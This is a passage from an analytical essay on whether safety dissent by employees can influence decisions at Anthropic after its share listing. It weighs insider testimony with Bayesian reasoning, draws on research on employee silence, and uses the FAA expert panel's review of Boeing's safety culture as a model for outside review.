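Anthropic's market value closed its first day at about $1.76 trillion, Nolan reported, and had slipped closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. At the lower figure, a 1% fall costs shareholders $10 billion. Anthropic had no public share price when the Gulf message leaked in 2025. If a memo like the one about Trump leaked now, it could cause a sell-off before Amodei had time to apologize. Nolan had already named Amodei's reputation as one of the risks in an article on the prospectus.

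Employees also have a lot to lose. On the morning of the listing, Palazzolo expected many of them to become millionaires, if not billionaires (*Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*). Fore compared Anthropic with SpaceX, whose listing made thousands of current and former staff millionaires and left about 400 of them with stakes worth more than $100 million.

Suppose an engineer has $3 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. She gets $62,500 in shares for each month she stays, on top of her salary. If she thinks criticising a release might get her pushed out, even a small chance of that puts a lot of money at risk, and she can always tell herself she'll speak up after the next portion vests. Her colleagues own shares too, and some may be counting on the share price to buy a house.

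Once an employee has sold some shares, she can afford to argue, be fired and never work again. Jacob Coxon, who left before his Anthropic shares vested, still had his shares in OpenAI. Some Anthropic employees had also sold part of their holdings privately before the listing. Wealth could therefore make long-serving staff more likely to dissent and recent hires, who have yet to receive most of their shares, less likely to.

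The listing could also lead the people best able to dissent to leave. The early, safety-minded employees have the most stock to sell and know the leaders personally. If many of them retire, newcomers would have fewer colleagues who remember what Anthropic originally promised. Palazzolo asked whether there would be an exodus, but that isn't known yet.

The listing also gives staff some new protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. If Anthropic misled investors about a safety test, an employee could report that even if no rule in the RSP covered it, but she would need to point to a misleading statement.

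### Speaking up during the sale

The best evidence against a chilling effect is that Hubinger and Samuel Marks, both team leaders, posted their warnings about human extinction on X in September 2026, while the company was preparing to sell shares. Fortune dates the confidential filing to early June. Companies at that stage usually tell staff to say as little as possible in public, because US law restricts how they may promote an offering. Hubinger was still in his post after the listing.

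They are senior people, though, and they spoke before the shares began trading. The insiders who spoke to Axios five days after trading began were anonymous, but they were discussing unreleased models and had good reasons to hide their names whether or not Anthropic was listed. A serving employee who criticised a particular release by name while the share price was falling would test the company's tolerance much more.

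## How far can insider accounts be trusted?

For now, outsiders have to rely on what people have already said about Anthropic, and those people had very different jobs and motives. An account deserves more trust if the speaker could have seen what they describe, gains little by saying it, and gives details that others could disprove. The table ranks the usual kinds of source by how far they can be trusted on whether a safety concern from staff can change a decision.

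| Rank | Source | Access | Incentive | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaked messages | Direct, but only to what the writer told staff | The writer wants to persuade staff; the leaker chooses what to leak | Yes; the writer can confirm or deny the wording |
| 2 | Named leavers | Good for their own job, and out of date before long | Free of the boss, but keen to believe they were right to go | Partly; former colleagues can contradict them |
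| 3 | Named current staff | Good and recent for their own team | Salary, shares and loyalty | Partly; colleagues rarely contradict them in public |
| 4 | Anonymous sources | Anything from excellent to poor | Less fear, but also no cost for exaggerating | Only the reporter can |
| 5 | Leaders' interviews | The widest, except for what staff hide from leaders | The strongest reason to praise the company | Yes for money and dates, hardly at all for mood |
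| 6 | Second-hand rumour | None | Unknown | Almost never |

Leaders rank fifth because an employee who is afraid to argue with Dario Amodei is less likely to tell him so than to tell anyone else, even though he knows more about Anthropic than almost anybody. On other questions he would rank much higher. For example, the prospectus supports his statement that the company delayed a training run, and few junior employees could know the reasons as well as he does.

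Leaked messages are the most trustworthy of these accounts because Amodei didn't write them for reporters, and his apology for the March 2026 memo confirmed that it was real. However, the two best-known leaks are his own words, so they are good evidence of how frankly he talks to staff but reveal very little about whether anyone argued back.

### A rumour about morale

In August 2026 Brian Roemmele, a technology commentator, claimed that morale at Anthropic was collapsing, citing an investor he didn't name. Investors don't normally sit in on team meetings, so this one presumably heard the story from an employee. If the employee, the investor and Roemmele each had an 80% chance of passing it on accurately, the chance that it reached readers intact was about 51% (0.8³). Even then, the employee might have been wrong about how colleagues felt.

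The credibility of the investor's claim depends heavily on motive, which readers can't know. Someone hoping to buy shares cheaply before the listing would benefit from a gloomy story. But someone who already owned a large stake would lose money if people believed it, so the claim would be much more credible coming from them.

It is also hard to say what evidence would disprove the claim. Anthropic kept hiring quickly that summer, but a company can do that while its employees are miserable. Jacob Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh resigned within a few weeks of the rumour, which someone who already believed it could take as confirmation, but two resignations among several thousand people would be unremarkable. Roemmele's investor may have been right, but the claim shouldn't change anyone's opinion much.

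### Who speaks, and what they leave out

Better sources than this one still give a distorted picture when combined, because the people who speak about Anthropic differ from those who don't. This selection effect starts before anyone joins, since people who find the mission silly probably don't apply or don't get in. The word "mission" appears six times on the company's careers page. Axios' *Anthropic job candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reported that an employee nominated for the task conducts each culture interview, in which candidates describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it.

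Employees who report that their colleagues care deeply about safety are probably right, but Anthropic selects for such people when hiring, so these reports don't show whether the company acts on what those colleagues say. The critics were hired through the same process, and Zarkesh, Coxon and Mrinank Sharma all objected as people who take the dangers of AI very seriously. Hardly anyone has heard from commercial staff who think the safety teams waste everybody's time, although their opinions would also help show how launch meetings go.

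Departures are a second filter. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 employees think its leaders ignore safety concerns. Over a year, half of those 20 resign, along with a tenth of the other 80.

| Group | People | Think leaders ignore concerns | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the start | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Those who stay | 82 | 10 | 12% |
| Those who leave | 18 | 10 | 56% |

A reporter who talked only to current staff and one who talked only to former staff would seem to describe two different companies, even though both quoted their sources accurately. The share among current staff also fell from 20% to 12%, although the leaders changed nothing.

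Shares and confidentiality duties affect what the remaining witnesses are willing to say. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, an interview about forfeiting his own shares, Coxon said that staff have to stay six months before their first shares vest. That gives newcomers a particular reason to stay quiet while the company's habits still look strange to them. Confidentiality agreements last longer and probably distort testimony more. Sharma could say that he felt pressure to set aside what matters most, but couldn't share the two documents in which he had explained it. People who leave can usually describe feelings and broad strategy without breaking an agreement. More specific testimony, such as an account of a meeting where somebody let a bad test result pass, would settle the most but is much riskier to give.

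Insider accounts can be wrong even when nobody has a motive to mislead, because people misremember. The applicants who remembered the culture interview's stock question differently may all be right, but nobody can now tell how many heard the dramatic version and how many exaggerated a milder one when retelling it. Most people would try hard to remember a question from a job interview, so a recollection of who backed down in a Slack argument two years ago deserves at least as much doubt, unless the person can produce the messages.

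Finally, reporters and editors choose what to print. The headline on Huamani's longer article overstated Coxon's time at Anthropic ninefold. The headline on Mills's report about unreleased models called them "too powerful to ever release", though some of the insiders in the article thought the problem was fixable. Newspapers are also unlikely to report that a researcher raised a concern and a manager dealt with it within days, so the public record would look much the same even if this happened at Anthropic every week.

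### Twenty-five people out of five thousand

Mills had more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story, but not all of them worked at Anthropic. Even if they had, 25 people would be 0.5% of 5,000 employees.

A small sample can be very informative if it is chosen at random. If 25 randomly chosen employees all said that the strongest models were unsafe to release, one could be 95% confident that at least 89% of the staff would agree (0.89 to the power of 25 is about 0.05). But reporters can't choose sources at random. They talk to people who are willing to talk, and those people introduce them to friends. If only 1% of the staff held this view, that would be 50 people, and a good reporter might well find 25 of them. So 25 interviews gathered this way can't show whether nearly everyone agrees or almost no one does.

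Employees' public praise is also weak evidence, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that Anthropic has a healthy culture, meaning one in which concerns can change decisions. If the culture is healthy, an employee who speaks publicly praises it with probability 0.9. If it is unhealthy, the probability is still 0.7, because most people are polite about their employer and many haven't noticed anything wrong. One employee's praise should then raise the reader's probability that the culture is healthy from 50% to about 56%.

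By Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of the two probabilities. One statement of praise moves the odds from 1:1 to 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3 to 1, a probability of 56%. Ten independent statements would move them to (0.9/0.7)¹⁰, or about 12 to 1, a probability of over 92%.

The arithmetic depends on the word "independent". Suppose a press officer may have picked all ten speakers and put forward only happy ones. Through that filter, an outsider would hear ten statements of praise from either kind of company. If *f* is the chance that the filter was there, the odds become:

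(*f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.9¹⁰) / (*f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.7¹⁰)

| Chance that a filter chose all ten speakers | Odds of a healthy culture after ten statements of praise |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12 to 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 100% | 1 to 1 |

If there is a 50% chance that only favorable accounts get through, ten glowing interviews provide about as much evidence as one glowing interview with a randomly chosen employee. Even a 10% chance removes most of their value as evidence. A press officer could filter accounts this way, but a hiring process that selects for belief in the mission could have the same effect to some extent, as could a share price that all the employees hope will rise.

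On the same invented numbers, a complaint is stronger evidence than a compliment. If everybody who doesn't praise the culture criticises it, the probability that a random employee complains is 0.1 in a healthy company and 0.3 in an unhealthy one, so one such complaint triples the odds that the company is unhealthy. It would take between four and five compliments to cancel it out. But reporters go looking for complaints. If those proportions held across 5,000 people, a healthy Anthropic would have 500 critics and an unhealthy one 1,500, and a reporter who needed 25 could find them in either. Counting critics is therefore almost as useless as counting admirers, and it matters much more what the critics describe and whether they give a date and a specific decision.

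### When a critic concedes something

A statement against interest is useful evidence because the speaker has a reason to leave it out. A critic who has just accused a company of recklessness would rather not add that he never saw it cut corners. Suppose he would volunteer this 40% of the time if it were true, and 10% of the time if he had seen corners cut. His concession would then multiply the odds that he never saw corners cut by four, a larger shift than five ordinary compliments would produce together.

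That calculation assumes the critic was in a position to see corners being cut. A critic who worked far from the relevant decisions would make the same concession just as often at a company that cut corners constantly, so the ratio would be 1 to 1 and the concession would not be evidence either way. Coxon's concession, after four months in pretraining, is closer to this case. He also forfeited shares, which is good evidence that he meant what he said but no evidence that he was right.

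Ivan Vendrov's remark that the early leadership was very responsive to criticism is stronger evidence, because he was describing replies he had received himself. However, it concerns a company of about forty people.

### Research on people who keep quiet

None of this helps with employees who say nothing. Psychologists and management researchers have studied such employees at other companies, and their findings suggest that people may not know, or may not tell you, whether they feel free to speak.

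For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 people who worked full time in industries such as finance, consulting and pharmaceuticals while studying for a business degree in the evenings or at weekends. Each interview lasted 25 to 45 minutes. They asked whether people generally felt comfortable taking problems to their bosses, then whether they had ever felt unable to, and what had stopped them.

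"An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence" (2003) draws on interviews with 40 employees. About half (51%) said they were generally comfortable speaking up, yet 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. Only six had never had that experience, so at least 14 of the roughly 20 who called themselves comfortable had kept something important to themselves. An Anthropic employee who says that people there feel free to speak could likewise be sincere and still have held back an important concern.

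Fear of dismissal was a smaller part of the explanation than one might expect. People could give more than one reason for their silence:

| Reason | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Lack of experience, tenure or rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| A hierarchical or unsupportive organisation | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| It would make no difference | 25% |
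| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Fear of harming or embarrassing someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive or distant supervisor | 20% |

A rule against retaliation deals with only some of these reasons for staying silent. It can't do much for someone who likes her team leader and doesn't want to embarrass him, or for a new hire who assumes that everybody else understands the test better than she does. At a company where over half the staff may have arrived within a year, inexperience could be the most common reason.

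Some of those who spoke up selectively said they could raise problems with a particular task, but not broader concerns about the organisation. This is uncomfortably similar to the stories from Anthropic, in which staff argue happily about wording and data. Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 thought colleagues knew about the same issue and felt just as uneasy about raising it. One woman at an internet consulting firm recalled, "A lot of people quit. They didn't think it would make a difference."

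The sample was small, young and self-selected (the students volunteered for a chance to win a restaurant voucher), so the 85% is not a reliable estimate for Anthropic. The answers also relied on memory. Milliken and colleagues thought that vanity would, if anything, have led the students to underreport their silence, since business students like to see themselves as people who speak their minds.

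Morrison later returned to the subject with Kelly See and Caitlin Pan. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes their laboratory experiment and two surveys, which found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence. At Anthropic, the belief that somebody will build extremely powerful AI whatever the company does could easily produce that feeling, even in a researcher with a good manager.

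Whether people speak up also depends heavily on their team. Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) studied an office furniture maker with about 5,000 employees, roughly the same size as Anthropic in late 2026. She defined psychological safety as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking" and measured it by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you". She received answers from 427 people in 51 teams, 86% of those she asked.

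Teams that felt safer also showed more "learning behaviour", such as asking for feedback and talking about errors. The correlation was 0.80 when team members rated their own behaviour and 0.60 when managers outside the team rated it, so it is unlikely that the members were just flattering themselves. The correlation doesn't prove that feeling safe causes people to discuss errors, since a team that discusses errors without anyone suffering for it will presumably come to feel safe.

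Her most useful finding for weighing testimony is that roughly 39% of the variation in people's answers about safety came from which team they belonged to. A standard formula in survey research converts this figure into the number of independent answers that a group of teammates is worth. For ten people from one team, it gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.39), or about 2.2. If Anthropic's teams varied as much as the furniture maker's, ten compliments from a single team would move the odds in the earlier example to about 1.7 to 1 rather than 12 to 1, before allowing for any press officer's influence.

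Edmondson had found something similar in hospitals. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, she said the differences she saw were "very much a local phenomenon", specific to work groups of four to 20 people and the doctors and nurse managers in them. At one extreme, a nurse who had made a mistake felt that her manager had treated her like a naughty two-year-old, while other nurse managers in the study discussed their own mistakes with staff. Because groups varied this much, a single answer about whether a hospital had an open culture would have been meaningless.

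The same research suggests that complaint counts are hard to interpret. Edmondson expected well-led units to have fewer drug errors. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, she found higher detected error rates in the units whose members thought better of their nurse managers. She explained that the detected rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. There were only eight units, so other differences between them could have contributed, but the reasoning applies to any reporting system. If Anthropic announced that noncompliance reports had tripled, safety might have got worse or staff might have started to trust the channel, and one would need to look at the reports to know which.

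### How a panel investigated Boeing

An expert panel did roughly this at Boeing, looking at the reports along with much else. Congress ordered the review in a 2020 law, after two fatal crashes of the company's 737 MAX airliner. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, chose the members, who included a NASA psychologist specialising in safety culture. They worked from March 2023 to February 2024.

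FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* draws on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys conducted by Boeing and two trade unions, and more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each. The panel interviewed FAA staff, as well as Boeing employees at every level from the production line to the board of directors.

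The combination mattered because each kind of evidence exposed gaps in the others. Boeing's documents named Speak Up, a confidential reporting portal launched in 2019, as a preferred way to report safety concerns. In interviews, employees said they didn't trust its anonymity and would rather tell their managers. The panel then looked into concerns that reached managers and couldn't confirm that anyone systematically recorded and resolved them. An executive who looked only at the formal system would have missed many of the concerns staff raised.

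The panel concluded that senior management and the rest of the organisation were disconnected on safety culture. Several of its other findings help to explain how leaders could have missed this:

- Managers who decided pay and promotions might also have to investigate safety reports from within their own reporting chain.
- People who filed reports didn't consistently learn what had come of them.
- Boeing counted how many employees had completed its safety training, but had no measure of whether they had learned anything.
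- More than 1,000 Boeing employees carried out checks on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised to protect them from interference, but some still described changes in their leaders' behaviour and new assignments they hadn't asked for. When the panel requested figures on whether the protections worked, Boeing supplied none.

Some of the most revealing details came from documents that an interviewer would not have thought to ask about. In August 2023, during the panel's review, Boeing changed a line in its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation". Product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual bonus award for 2022.

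The inquiry had weaknesses too. Boeing's lawyers briefed some employees before their interviews, and two company contacts handled all the panel's requests. Confidentiality agreements kept proprietary information out of the report. The panel acknowledged that it had relied mainly on qualitative methods, and it often wrote "many employees" or "some employees" where a percentage would have been more useful.

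A well-designed survey question can supply what those phrases lack. In May 2024 Boeing asked its staff whether they agreed that "Schedule pressures do not cause my team to lower our standards." Only 47% answered favourably, according to documents obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024). The question works because it concerns a specific pressure on the employee's own team, and employees can answer it honestly without accusing anyone by name.

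Finding the problems was easier than fixing them. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone (FAA, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, 2024). But in January 2024, shortly before the panel finished its review, the cover over an unused exit had blown out of a Boeing 737-9 in flight. After investigating, the National Transportation Safety Board asked the FAA to convene another independent review of safety culture at Boeing's airliner business (NTSB, *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*).

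### What Anthropic could allow

Anthropic could permit most of this without publishing any secrets. The interviews would be the simplest part. An outside team could draw 250 names at random from the full staff list, nearly 5% of the company, and interview those employees without a lawyer preparing them first. If even 2% of employees knew of a serious concern that had gone nowhere, the sample would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one of them, though that person would still have to be willing to talk. The six METR evaluators already working inside Anthropic could finish the interviews in 11 weeks if each did about four a week. METR had completed one interview for its 2025 review of the company's sabotage assessment when the review came out.

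Anthropic could also let outsiders read its documents under confidentiality agreements, as Boeing did. The obvious documents to share are the noncompliance reports, the findings on each, and the quarterly updates to the board. Outside review would help with the hotline's main weakness, which is that an executive close to the disputed decisions judges the reports.

Anthropic would be easier to investigate than Boeing in one respect, because its staff argue on Slack, where every message has a date. The Boeing panel couldn't trace what employees had told their managers, since much of it wasn't systematically recorded. At Anthropic, investigators could pick 50 safety objections at random from the past year and check who answered each one, what reasons they gave, and whether a plan changed. The results wouldn't depend on people's memories or on what reporters chose to cover, and they would include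 concerns that were resolved quietly as well as those that became scandals. This method would miss concerns that nobody typed, so the interviews would still be necessary. Investigators would also need access to the private channels where staff discuss restricted research, and Anthropic might reasonably limit that access to one or two people.

A survey would need to be better protected from the company. Outsiders should write the questions, perhaps starting with Boeing's question about schedule pressure. They should also report the answers by team wherever a team is large enough to keep individuals anonymous.

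Two of the conditions at Boeing would be hard to reproduce. Congress ordered that review, whereas Anthropic would have to volunteer for one and could end it if the findings were unwelcome. Anthropic could reduce this worry by agreeing in advance that the investigators may publish their conclusions, whatever they are, and say where the company has removed evidence. The second difficulty has arisen since November. If Anthropic asked its staff about schedule pressure and only 47% answered favourably, the result would matter to shareholders as well as safety researchers, and the company's lawyers might not want the question asked.
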